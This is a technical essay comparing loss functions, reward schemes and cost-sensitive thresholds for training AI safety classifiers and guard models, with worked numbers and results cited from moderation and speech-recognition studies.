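| Signed margin | Likelihood loss | Its gradient | Hinge loss | Sigmoid error | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 | 1.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 |
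| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

At a margin of 3, likelihood loss and sigmoid error have almost equal gradients with respect to the score, but at −4 the gradient of likelihood loss is more than fifty times that of sigmoid error. An example at −4 has a gradient about 21 times as large as one at 3 under likelihood loss, but less than half as large under sigmoid error.

Whether this is good depends on why the example has a margin of −4. If an annotator labelled a harmless recipe as harmful, the classifier was right, and ignoring the example keeps it from learning the mistake. If the example is a new kind of jailbreak that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, the developer wants the classifier to learn from it, but the sigmoid loss ignores it too. The loss depends only on the margin, so it treats both cases the same way.

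In an idealised case where gradient descent acts directly on one example's score in very small steps, moving the margin from −4 to 0 takes about 13 times as long under sigmoid error as under likelihood loss. Starting from −8, it takes over 300 times as long. In a real classifier, examples share parameters, so learning from similar attacks can also raise the margin of a badly misclassified one, but an attack unlike anything else in the training set doesn't benefit in this way. Developers can reduce the problem by training with likelihood loss first and switching to a smoothed error once few examples are badly misclassified.

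The sigmoid is a consistent surrogate, though it is not convex. For a text that is harmful with probability 0.7, the expected sigmoid error at score $s$ is

$$0.7\,\sigma(-s) + 0.3\,\sigma(s) = 0.7 - 0.4\,\sigma(s),$$

which keeps falling as $s$ grows. The best score is therefore infinite, and it is also infinite for a text with a 51% or a 99% chance of harm. As with hinge loss, the ideal classifier leaves the texts that look harmful unranked, which makes it unsuitable for a very low false-alarm rate.

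### The evidence from speech

Juang, Chou and Lee compared MCE with maximum likelihood on two tasks. The first was recognising the similar-sounding English letters b, c, d, e, g, p, t, v and z over telephone lines. A hundred speakers recorded each letter twice, once for training and once for testing. The recogniser trained by maximum likelihood was right on 89% of the training recordings and 76% of the test recordings. Ten rounds of MCE training raised these figures to 99% and 88%, halving the test error. The second task was recognising strings of up to seven spoken digits, with about 8,600 strings each for training and testing. MCE cut the share of strings with any mistake from 1.4% to 0.95%.

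These gains are large, but they don't show how MCE compares with the cross-entropy loss used to train safety classifiers. In these experiments, maximum likelihood means fitting a separate statistical model to the sound of each word, without regard to the other words. Cross-entropy already trains a safety classifier to tell the classes apart, because the loss depends on the probability of the label given the text. Its closest counterpart in speech is maximum mutual information, which Juang and colleagues acknowledge had also shown significant advantages over maximum likelihood. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training the classes against each other, which cross-entropy also does.

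Their argument for MCE partly carries over. They point out that the hidden Markov model, the statistical model they use for speech, is not the true distribution of speech sounds, and that the best fit of a wrong model need not give the fewest errors. Similarly, a linear probe may be unable to express the true probability of harm, and fitting probabilities far from the threshold can worsen its decision boundary. The argument is weaker for a guard model with billions of parameters, which is less constrained. Its greater capacity also makes overfitting more likely, and MCE does not prevent that. Shimodaira, Rokui and Nakai proposed a remedy for overfitting in MCE training in *Improving the Generalization Performance of the MCE/GPD Learning*.

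### Ramp loss, probabilistic smoothing and soft F1

Ramp loss bounds hinge loss by subtracting a shifted copy of it:

$$L_{\text{ramp}}(m) = \max(0,\,1-m) - \max(0,\,-1-m).$$

Ramp loss is 0 for margins above 1, rises linearly to 2 as the margin falls to −1, and stays at 2 below that. At the four margins in the table, its values are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. An example at a margin of −4 has no gradient under ramp loss and a very small one under the sigmoid. Hasan and Pal (2015), in *A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss*, describe earlier work that trained support vector machines with ramp loss using the concave-convex procedure, which solves a sequence of convex problems. Each round leaves out the examples whose margins were below −1 at the end of the previous round, and training was faster than for an ordinary support vector machine. Whether ramp loss remains consistent when an attacker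 can alter the inputs is a separate question.

Hasan and Pal's own proposal keeps the logarithm and changes the probability inside it. With a weak prior that treats the two classes alike, their loss is approximately

$$L(m) = -\log\bigl(0.01 + 0.98\,\sigma(\gamma m)\bigr).$$

The probability of the given label can never fall below 1%, so the loss levels off at about 4.6 however wrong the classifier is. The same formula is the ordinary likelihood loss for a model that assumes each label has a 1% chance of being flipped at random. A developer can therefore limit the loss while still working with probabilities, and can set the limit from an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

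Bounded losses are harder to optimise because they can have many local minima. Hasan and Pal reproduce results from an earlier comparison on four small medical data sets. Logistic regression made 323 training errors in total, a linear support vector machine made 322, and a classifier trained on a sigmoid loss, with a search algorithm designed for that loss, made 285. On two of the data sets, a combinatorial search for the classifier with the fewest errors reduced the count from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 25, so the algorithm for the sigmoid loss had not found the true minimum. Fewer training errors need not mean fewer errors on new data. Hasan and Pal report that their own loss gave better results than logistic regression and linear support vector machines on benchmarks that included product reviews, with a larger advantage when the data contained noisy outliers.

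Soft F1 smooths a different count. F1 depends on three totals: harmful texts caught, harmful texts missed and benign texts flagged. Soft F1 replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the classifier's probability of harm $p_i$. Let $T$ be the sum of $p_i$ over the harmful texts in a batch, $F$ the sum over the benign texts, and $P$ the number of harmful texts. Then

$$L = 1 - \frac{2T}{T + F + P}.$$

Because the formula is a ratio of sums, the effect of one text depends on the rest of the batch. If a batch has no harmful text, $T = 0$, so the loss is 1 whatever the classifier does and the gradient is zero. This is a problem in practice when harmful text is rare. About 7% of the examples in ToxicChat, a public set of user prompts, are toxic, so a random batch of 16 has no toxic examples nearly a third of the time.

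Soft F1 also sets the trade-off between missed harmful texts and false alarms. Suppose $T = 0.8P$ and $F = 0.2P$, which gives a soft F1 of 0.8. Differentiating the formula shows that raising the probability on a harmful text then counts 1.5 times as much as lowering it by the same amount on a benign one. Training therefore favours flagging any text with more than a 40% chance of harm. In general, the implied cut-off is half the F1 score, so it is never above 50%. Soft F1 is a poor match for a service that can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand, because such a service will usually need a much stricter cut-off. Soft F1 also has very small gradients on badly missed examples, because a score affects $L$ only through a sigmoid.

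### Which losses withstand wrong labels?

The strongest theoretical argument for bounded losses concerns label noise. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010), Long and Servedio studied boosting methods, which build a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules, and focused on those that minimise a convex loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows. For any such method and any rate of random label flips above zero, they constructed a data set that the method learns well from clean labels but on which it does no better than guessing once the flips are added.

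The cause is a weakness that likelihood loss and hinge loss share, which is that the loss on a wrongly labelled example grows with the margin. The method shifts the boundary to reduce that loss, and so misclassifies correctly labelled examples. A probe is also a weighted sum of fixed features, so it could in principle fail in the same way. However, this is a worst-case result, and it does not show that real moderation data is structured like the examples Long and Servedio built.

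Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), gave a condition that rules the problem out. A two-class loss is symmetric if the loss on a label and the loss on the opposite label always add up to the same constant. The sigmoid error is symmetric, because $\sigma(-m) + \sigma(m) = 1$. Now flip each label with probability $q$. The expected loss of an example becomes

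$$(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\bigl(1-\ell(m)\bigr) = q + (1-2q)\,\ell(m).$$

Label noise adds a constant to the average loss and shrinks the rest by a fixed factor, so the same classifier minimises the average loss on noisy and clean labels as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Ramp loss is also symmetric, since its values for the two possible labels always sum to 2. Likelihood loss is not symmetric, because flipping a label changes it by the full margin.

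The guarantee matters less when data and capacity are unlimited. In that case, if 10% of the labels were flipped at random, likelihood training would give a text with a 70% chance of being harmful a probability of 0.66. This error would not change how the texts are ranked. Symmetric losses have an advantage when the classifier cannot express the true probabilities, or when it has enough capacity to memorise the wrong labels in a finite training set.

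Real labelling mistakes are also not random flips. Suppose annotators pass 30% of the harmful texts as benign but flag only 5% of the benign ones. The same calculation gives harmful texts a weight of 0.4 and benign texts a weight of 0.9, so training on the noisy labels gives a miss less than half the weight of a false alarm. The symmetric loss avoids the failure possible with a convex loss, but it minimises the wrong mixture of misses and false alarms.

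Sigmoid error also hides disagreement between annotators. The team that labelled the Aegis safety data set reached 74% agreement, and much of the disagreement presumably reflects texts on which reasonable people differ. If seven annotators in ten call a text harmful, likelihood loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.7, which records the disagreement, while sigmoid error is lowest at complete certainty that the text is harmful. Sigmoid error discounts the minority's labels whether they are mistakes or a reasonable view, so a moderation team loses the information it needs to send contested texts to a human reviewer.

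Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), offers a compromise. If $p$ is the probability of the given label, the loss is

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $q$ is now a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 the formula becomes likelihood loss, and at $q = 1$ it is the sigmoid error. The gradient has size $p^q(1-p)$. With $q = 0.7$, an example at a margin of −4 has a gradient of 0.059, about three times that of the sigmoid error but still far below the 0.982 of likelihood loss. Zhang and Sabuncu's motive was that the fully symmetric loss, for all its robustness, trained deep networks poorly on difficult data, which fits the slow escape from −4 calculated above.

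Some evidence suggests that ordinary training copes well enough with noisy labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter encoder with plain cross-entropy on 127,465 labelled conversations, after corrupting a share of the training labels at random. Na reports that the encoder kept a strong F1 even when a large fraction of the labels were wrong, and relates this to training for a single pass over the data, which leaves little opportunity to memorise mistakes. The injected errors were independent of the text, so the test does not cover systematic labelling errors. A developer worried about random errors might try shorter training before changing the loss.

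### Rewarding a correct verdict

Many recent guard models are trained to minimise a smoothed error, although their developers call the method reinforcement learning. The guard model reads a text, often writes reasoning, and samples a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and training raises the expected reward.

Take a guard model that samples its verdict directly, without reasoning. It gives the correct verdict with probability $\sigma(m)$, so its expected reward is

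$$\sigma(m) = 1 - \sigma(-m).$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising $\sigma(-m)$, the sigmoid error with a slope setting of 1. If the model reasons first, the probability of a correct verdict is an average over all the reasoning it might write. The expected error is still one minus that probability, and $m$ can be the log-odds of reaching the correct verdict. The symmetry argument also applies. Na remarks that the classical noise-robust losses have no clean counterpart for free-form reasoning, but a verdict reward comes close because it ignores the wording of the reasoning and applies a bounded, symmetric loss to the outcome.

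In practice, developers estimate the gradient from samples, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same text, gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, and makes outputs with positive advantages more likely. With a 0/1 reward, the gradient is on average proportional to $p(1-p)$, the slope of the sigmoid error, where $p$ is the probability of a correct verdict.

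Most versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation within the group. In a large group the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the gradient becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the corresponding loss is $2\arcsin\sqrt{1-p}$. This loss is still bounded and symmetric, but its gradient shrinks less on badly misclassified examples. At a margin of −4, the gradient is 27% of its value at zero margin, compared with 7% for the plain sigmoid error.

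When groups are small, training can again neglect texts that the model gets badly wrong. If every output in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that text. At a margin of −4, the model gives the correct verdict 1.8% of the time, so the chance of at least one correct verdict is only about a quarter in a group of 16 and 7% in a group of four. Likelihood loss avoids this problem because it gets the correct verdict from the label and doesn't need the model to sample it.

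### Guard models trained with verdict rewards

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) used this method without supervised training beforehand. They started from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave it a list of safety policies, and had it reason before answering "safe" or "unsafe". They rewarded it for following the output format and for giving a correct verdict. The model produced four outputs for each of about 10,000 public training examples. They compared the result with a version that skipped reinforcement learning and one that left out the reasoning.

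| Test set | F1 without reinforcement learning | F1 without reasoning | F1 of RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| Aegis | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| XSTest | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |

Reinforcement learning raised F1 on all six sets, though F1 barely rose on OpenAI Moderation and more than doubled on XSTest. In this comparison, training on 10,000 labelled examples beat prompting alone. Zheng and colleagues did not fine-tune the same model on the same examples with ordinary supervised training, so the comparison cannot establish whether a verdict reward beats likelihood loss. On adversarial prompts from WildGuardTest, which was not in the training data, RSafe had an F1 of 0.668 against 0.609 for LlamaGuard, but the two guards also differ in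 base model and data.

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, first used supervised training on 123,000 examples with written reasoning to build a guard model for text and images. They then ran the model four times on each example and kept only those it got wrong every time. They joined pairs of these hard examples to make a fifth of the roughly 12,000 examples they used for reinforcement learning, with groups of 16.

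Selecting the hard examples counteracts the weak gradient on bad misses, but it also picks out mislabelled examples. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the guard contradicts every one of them, while it fails four times on 8% of the correctly labelled examples. About 20% of the selected examples then have wrong labels, ten times the original rate. Symmetry gives some protection at that level of noise.

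Half of the reward in GuardReasoner-VL depends on the verdict about the user's prompt and half on the verdict about the model's reply. Another term reduces the penalty for mistakes when the reasoning is longer, to encourage more thought on difficult inputs. Liu, Zhai and colleagues found that supervised training with reasoning did better than supervised training on labels alone, and that removing the length term, the joined examples or the schedule for the size of the updates each made the final model worse. None of these ablations changes only the loss. GuardReasoner-VL also did worse on text prompts than GuardReasoner, an earlier text-only guard whose second stage uses a preference loss on pairs of outputs. The 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL had an average F1 of 79.9, against 81.1 for the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, though the newer model also had to learn to handle images.

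In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested verdict rewards on three policy-violation tasks built from the company's production data. They report that models trained by reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised models trained on tens of thousands. The shape of the loss is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the data needed, because a verdict reward contains no more information than the label. More likely, reinforcement learning adjusts reasoning that the base model can already do, while supervised training has to teach the task from labels or from someone else's reasoning.

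When Liu, Lu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, accuracy soon stopped improving, and the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until the model gave little more than a verdict. This is not surprising, since the reasoning affects the expected error only if it changes the verdict. They therefore added rewards for format, length and the quality of the reasoning, which another language model judged against a rubric.

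Most later developers have combined supervised training with reinforcement learning. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes one pass of supervised training on 80,000 examples followed by GRPO on 11,000, and *AdaGuard* (2026) also starts with a weighted likelihood loss. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) justifies the second stage by reporting that heavy supervised training made the guard flag more harmless inputs. *ProGuard* (2025) omits supervised training, on the ground that imitating a teacher's reasoning limits variety and makes the guard wordy. Liu, Lu and colleagues found that the model followed its instructions less well without supervised training, but that supervised training made it invent facts more often to support the right verdict.

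The rewards in these systems are often unequal, but not between misses and false alarms, the distinction that matters most for deployment. *GSPR* (2025) sets separate weights for the safety verdict and the harm category. *AdaGuard* distinguishes fully correct from partly correct verdicts, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) penalises long outputs only when every verdict is right. RSafe and GuardReasoner-VL give a miss and a false alarm the same reward of zero, so they minimise the plain error rate on the training set's mix of harmful and benign text. For RSafe, each source was half harmful and half benign, which is very different from the traffic of a public service.

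### Scores after reinforcement learning

The theory predicts that a verdict reward pushes a guard's probabilities towards 0 and 1. Liu, Lu and colleagues observed scores bunched at these two ends, which hurt the measures that depend on ranking, including recall at a fixed precision of 90%. They attribute the bunching to the model's reasoning, which usually states the conclusion before the model writes the verdict and so makes the verdict nearly certain.

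Na's results suggest that the reasoning is at least part of the cause. The reasoning guard in that study, GuardReasoner, was trained on supervised examples and preference pairs, with no verdict reward, and its scores were polarised too. At a strict false-alarm rate, it caught far less harmful text than the plain encoder. Reasoning did not improve F1 either, which was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, using the same base model, data and single pass of supervised training. Sampling the reasoning again changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. This consistency would also limit what a model could learn from a verdict reward, since a group of outputs that all agree provides no gradient.

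As a remedy, Liu, Lu and colleagues propose sampling several lines of reasoning for the same text and averaging the resulting probabilities. The average is smoother, but it requires one full generation per sample and is still coarse. If each line of reasoning ends in near-certainty, 16 samples can give only about 17 distinct scores. The strictest threshold then flags only prompts that receive a unanimous "unsafe" verdict. If more than one benign prompt in a thousand receives that verdict, no threshold on the averaged score can bring the false-alarm rate down to 0.1%.

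## Unequal costs for missed harm and false alarms

Most of the losses described so far penalize a miss and a false alarm equally, but in deployment the two are rarely equally harmful. Helping someone make a nerve agent could kill people, while refusing a chemistry student's question annoys the student and may lose a customer. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that no guardrail can let less harm through without blocking more legitimate text, making replies less useful or slowing the system down. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, so this claim is too strong in general. It does hold for a classifier whose scores are already fixed, and the developer of such a classifier has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

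### The threshold that costs imply

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold from the costs. Suppose a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, a false alarm costs $c_{\text{FA}}$ and a correct verdict costs nothing. If a text is harmful with probability $p$, letting it through costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

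$$p > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, which corresponds to a score of −4.595. Only this ratio matters, so the developer doesn't need to assign an absolute value to either error.

Elkan warns that cost tables are easy to get wrong. In a well-known German credit dataset, refusing a loan costs 0 if the customer is bad and 1 if the customer is good, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A moderation team can make the same mistake by counting review time as a cost only for false alarms. If every flag sends the text to a human reviewer, the review costs $r$ whether or not the text is harmful, and the threshold becomes $r/c_{\text{miss}}$. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a review, this is almost the same as the threshold from the simpler formula. When a miss costs only three times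 as much, the threshold is 0.33 instead of 0.25.

How bad an error is can also depend on the text. Elkan's example is credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment. In moderation, a developer might decide that missing an insult is four times as bad as a false alarm and that missing instructions for a weapon is 9,999 times as bad. The thresholds are then 0.2 and 0.0001. The developer can apply both if the classifier gives a separate score for each category, but not if it gives only a single probability of harm.

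### When harmful text is rare

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of ten million prompts, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and also flag 9,999 of the 9,999,000 benign ones. Only about 8.7% of its 10,949 flags would be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 50 misses and 9,999 false alarms together do as much harm as 14,949 false alarms. Without the classifier, the 1,000 misses would do as much harm as 99,000 false alarms. The classifier reduces the total harm by 85%, even though more than nine flags in ten are wrong. If each flag closed the user's account, a false alarm would be far more harmful, and the same classifier could do more harm than good.

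Rarity also affects how a developer should read the classifier's probabilities. Developers often train on data that is about half harmful, so the classifier learns probabilities for a world in which half of all text is harmful. Elkan proves a formula for converting them. If $b$ is the share of harmful text in training and $b'$ the share in use, a probability $p$ on the training scale becomes $p'$, where

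$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $b' = 0.0001$, the odds of harm shrink by a factor of 9,999, so the cost threshold of 0.01 in real traffic corresponds to 0.990 on the classifier's own scale. The high cost of a miss lowers the threshold, but the rarity of harm raises it by more. A developer who applied 0.01 directly to the classifier's output would flag every text with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

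The formula assumes that harmful text in use looks like harmful text in training, and likewise for benign text. Attackers who invent new jailbreaks violate this assumption for harmful text. The formula also requires accurate probabilities, and guard models tend to be overconfident. Elkan describes the same problem in naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank examples correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment, as Kramár and colleagues did for their probes.

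### Thresholds, class weights, resampling and focal loss

Developers have four common ways to deal with unequal costs or rare classes, and each does something different.

Moving the threshold leaves training alone. The developer trains with likelihood loss and flags a text when its score exceeds $\log(c_{\text{FA}}/c_{\text{miss}})$.

Class weighting puts the costs into the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right), \qquad w_{+1} = c_{\text{miss}}, \quad w_{-1} = c_{\text{FA}}.$$

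For a text that is harmful with probability $\eta$, the score that minimises the expected loss is

$$s = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \log\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{FA}}}.$$

With a cost ratio of 99, every ideal score rises by 4.595 and the threshold stays at zero. This gives the same verdicts as plain training with a threshold of −4.595. The ranking is also the same, so the AUC and the recall at any fixed false-alarm rate do not change. But the output is no longer the probability of harm, so a text with a 2% chance of harm gets 0.67.

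*On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, under mild conditions, adjusting the decision threshold and weighting the classes are both consistent for a measure that gives the two classes equal importance. In practice, class weights can change how the classifier ranks texts when it can't express the true probabilities, because it then has to fit some texts badly and the weights influence which ones.

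Resampling changes the training set. Elkan shows that a developer who wants a classifier with threshold $t_0$ to behave as if its threshold were $t$ should multiply the number of benign examples by

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-t_0}{t_0}.$$

For $t = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 0.5$, the factor is 1/99, so a million benign texts shrink to about 10,100. This is a serious problem for a service that cares about rare false alarms, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 of the original texts score above the threshold but only about ten of the remaining ones do. Repeating each harmful text 99 times keeps all the benign texts and gives the same average loss as a class weight of 99. Elkan advises training on the data as given and moving the threshold instead. He based this advice on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, on which rebalancing had little effect.

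Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, weights examples by how difficult they are. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly it discounts easy examples, and $\gamma = 0$ gives likelihood loss. The table shows the loss on a harmful text.

| Probability given to the correct label | Likelihood loss | Likelihood loss with a class weight of 99 | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ |
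|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 10.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 68.6 | 0.173 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 455.9 | 4.514 |

The class weight multiplies the loss in all three rows by the same number and would leave a benign text's loss unchanged. Focal loss barely changes the loss on the confident error but cuts the loss on the easy example by a factor of 100. It does the same for benign text, so a miss and an equally confident false alarm have the same focal loss. When benign text is plentiful and mostly easy, focal loss reduces the benign class's total influence, which may be why people mistake it for a cost-weighted loss. To penalize misses and false alarms differently, a developer has to add class weights to it.

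Focal loss also has almost the opposite effect to the sigmoid error. Its gradient has size 1.09 at a signed margin of −4, slightly more than that of likelihood loss, but only 0.0003 at a margin of 3. An example that the classifier gets badly wrong therefore has over 3,000 times the influence of one it gets comfortably right, compared with 21 times under likelihood loss. This makes wrong labels a correspondingly greater risk.

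Cost thresholds need special care after training with focal loss, because the output that minimizes this loss is not the probability of harm. With $\gamma = 2$, that output is about 0.58 for a text with a 70% chance of being harmful and about 0.15 for a text with a 1% chance. These outputs still rank texts by their probability of harm, but a threshold of 0.01 would flag any text with more than about a three-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

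### Why class weights can fade

Class weights can also lose their effect as a large network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the classifiers labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weighted classifiers were indistinguishable from the unweighted one. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference to this result.

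The maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues explains this. Giving a harmful prompt a weight of 99 is the same as including 99 copies of it, and extra copies do not move the separator that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain why the effect of the weights diminishes once the model can separate the training data.

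A small example shows how the effect of weighting fades as the classifier's coefficient grows. One harmful prompt sits at +1 on a line and one benign prompt at −1, and the harmful prompt has a weight of 99 in the loss. An unweighted linear classifier puts its boundary at 0, and likelihood training with the weight moves it towards the benign prompt by about $2.3/\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the size of the coefficient on the prompt's position. The boundary is at −0.46 when that size is 5, but at −0.046 when it has grown to 50.

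The effect of class weights on a safety classifier depends partly on how long developers train it. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs, or passes over the data, to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. Class weights will therefore affect a guard model trained for only a few epochs, but a developer who trains for longer may unintentionally change the balance between misses and false alarms. Class weights are more likely to lose their effect altogether on a probe trained for a long time on separable activations.

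Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect of class weights. This fits the explanation, since the penalty keeps $\lVert w\rVert$ from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Removing examples from one class changed the classifier's predictions, and class weights did not correct the resulting imbalance. This difference makes sense because deleting examples can remove some of those nearest to the boundary, while reweighting keeps them all.

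### Logit adjustment and heavier tails

Logit adjustment corrects for rare classes by adding a constant to each class's score. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022*, which applied the method (2022) to photographs of snakes, gives its two forms. If $f_y$ is the score of class $y$ and $\pi_y$ the share of class $y$ in the training data, the version for use after training picks the class with the highest value of

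$$f_y - \tau\log\pi_y,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The version for use during training adds $\tau\log\pi_y$ to each score before computing the likelihood loss.

Suppose 2% of the texts in a training set are harmful and $\tau = 1$. Applying the adjustment after training raises every score by 3.89, so the system flags any text with more than a 2% chance of harm. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that this rule minimizes the balanced error rate, which for a safety classifier is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The rule treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm because benign text is 49 times as common as harmful text. A developer may have a good reason to choose that ratio, but the rarity of harmful text does not justify it.

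The method also has the same problems as any correction to probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that unbiased results require probabilities that match observed frequencies. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the training version assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, and that this is hard to satisfy for a class with few examples. Jailbreaks are such a class, and attackers try to make new ones look different.

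During training, the adjustment lowers the signed margin of harmful texts by 3.89 and raises that of benign texts by the same amount. It therefore acts much like a margin loss, and *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) classifies one version as both an adjustment and a margin loss. When the margin $m$ is large, likelihood loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so lowering $m$ by 3.89 multiplies the loss by about 49. The adjustment then has the same effect as a class weight, and that effect fades in the same way. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) make this point about additive corrections in general in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, and say that such corrections need regularisation or early stopping to work.

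Their own remedy is to change the tail of the loss. A polynomially-tailed loss falls as a power of the margin, much more slowly than $e^{-m}$. One simple member of the family is

$$L(m) = \begin{cases} 2 - m & \text{if } m < 1 \\ 1/m & \text{if } m \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier halves this loss on every example in the tail, so the relative influence of the examples doesn't change as the weights grow. In the example with two prompts on a line, long training with this loss puts the boundary at −0.64 and keeps it there.

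Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with such a loss converges to a separator that depends on the class weights. They also analyse a case where one class is $k$ times as common as the other in training, but equally common in use. In this case, the maximum-margin separator has an error rate of at least 12.5%. With the $1/m$ tail and a weight of about $k^3$ on the rarer class, the error rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. The exponent is 3 because, under this loss, an example's margin grows only with the cube root of its weight. In experiments on images, the reweighted loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The gain over simply moving the threshold has not yet been measured for a safety classifier.

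### Comparisons on moderation data

In an older comparison, *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) tested class weights and focal loss on a public set of about two million comments, 8% of which are toxic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small encoder, for three epochs with four losses. The weighted versions of the losses give toxic examples more weight. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

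| Loss | AUC | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.981 | 0.384 | 0.889 | 0.536 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.981 | 0.328 | 0.923 | 0.485 |
| Focal loss | 0.982 | 0.402 | 0.884 | 0.552 |
| Weighted focal loss | 0.981 | 0.330 | 0.925 | 0.486 |

The four AUCs differ by at most 0.001, so the losses rank comments about equally well. The class weights raised recall by about three or four points and lowered precision by five to seven. Lowering the threshold also trades precision for recall, and in theory class weights do little else. Duchêne and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives improved on plain cross-entropy, though focal loss had the best AUC by a very small margin.

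Resampling probably explains much of the low precision. Before training, Duchêne and colleagues kept all the toxic comments but only a tenth of the others, which left about 310,000 comments, half of them toxic. This multiplied the odds of toxicity by ten. Their threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a probability of roughly 9% in the original data, which makes many false alarms likely. Adding class weights to data that was already balanced lowered the effective threshold further.

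More recent work on moderation has applied these losses to harder tasks. In *MUTEX*, Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) detect the particular words that make an Urdu post toxic. Their dataset is roughly balanced by post, with 54% of its 14,342 posts toxic, but in most posts fewer than 30% of the words are toxic, so a classifier that labels each word faces an imbalance. Their best model reached a token-level F1 of 60%. They credit 1.3 points to a layer that keeps neighbouring labels consistent and 1.4 to training on several kinds of source. The choice of loss would have to make a similar difference on this task to matter as much as these ordinary design choices.

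*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) describes the security company Javelin's family of encoders for detecting jailbreaks. The simplest uses plain cross-entropy. A larger one, Mahendra, adds focal loss with $\gamma = 2$. The most elaborate, Raudra, has separate outputs for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a language model reads. For Raudra, Datta and Rajasekar searched over the learning rate, $\gamma$ and the weights of the two labels, and chose $\gamma = 3$ with weights of 1.5 and 1.0.

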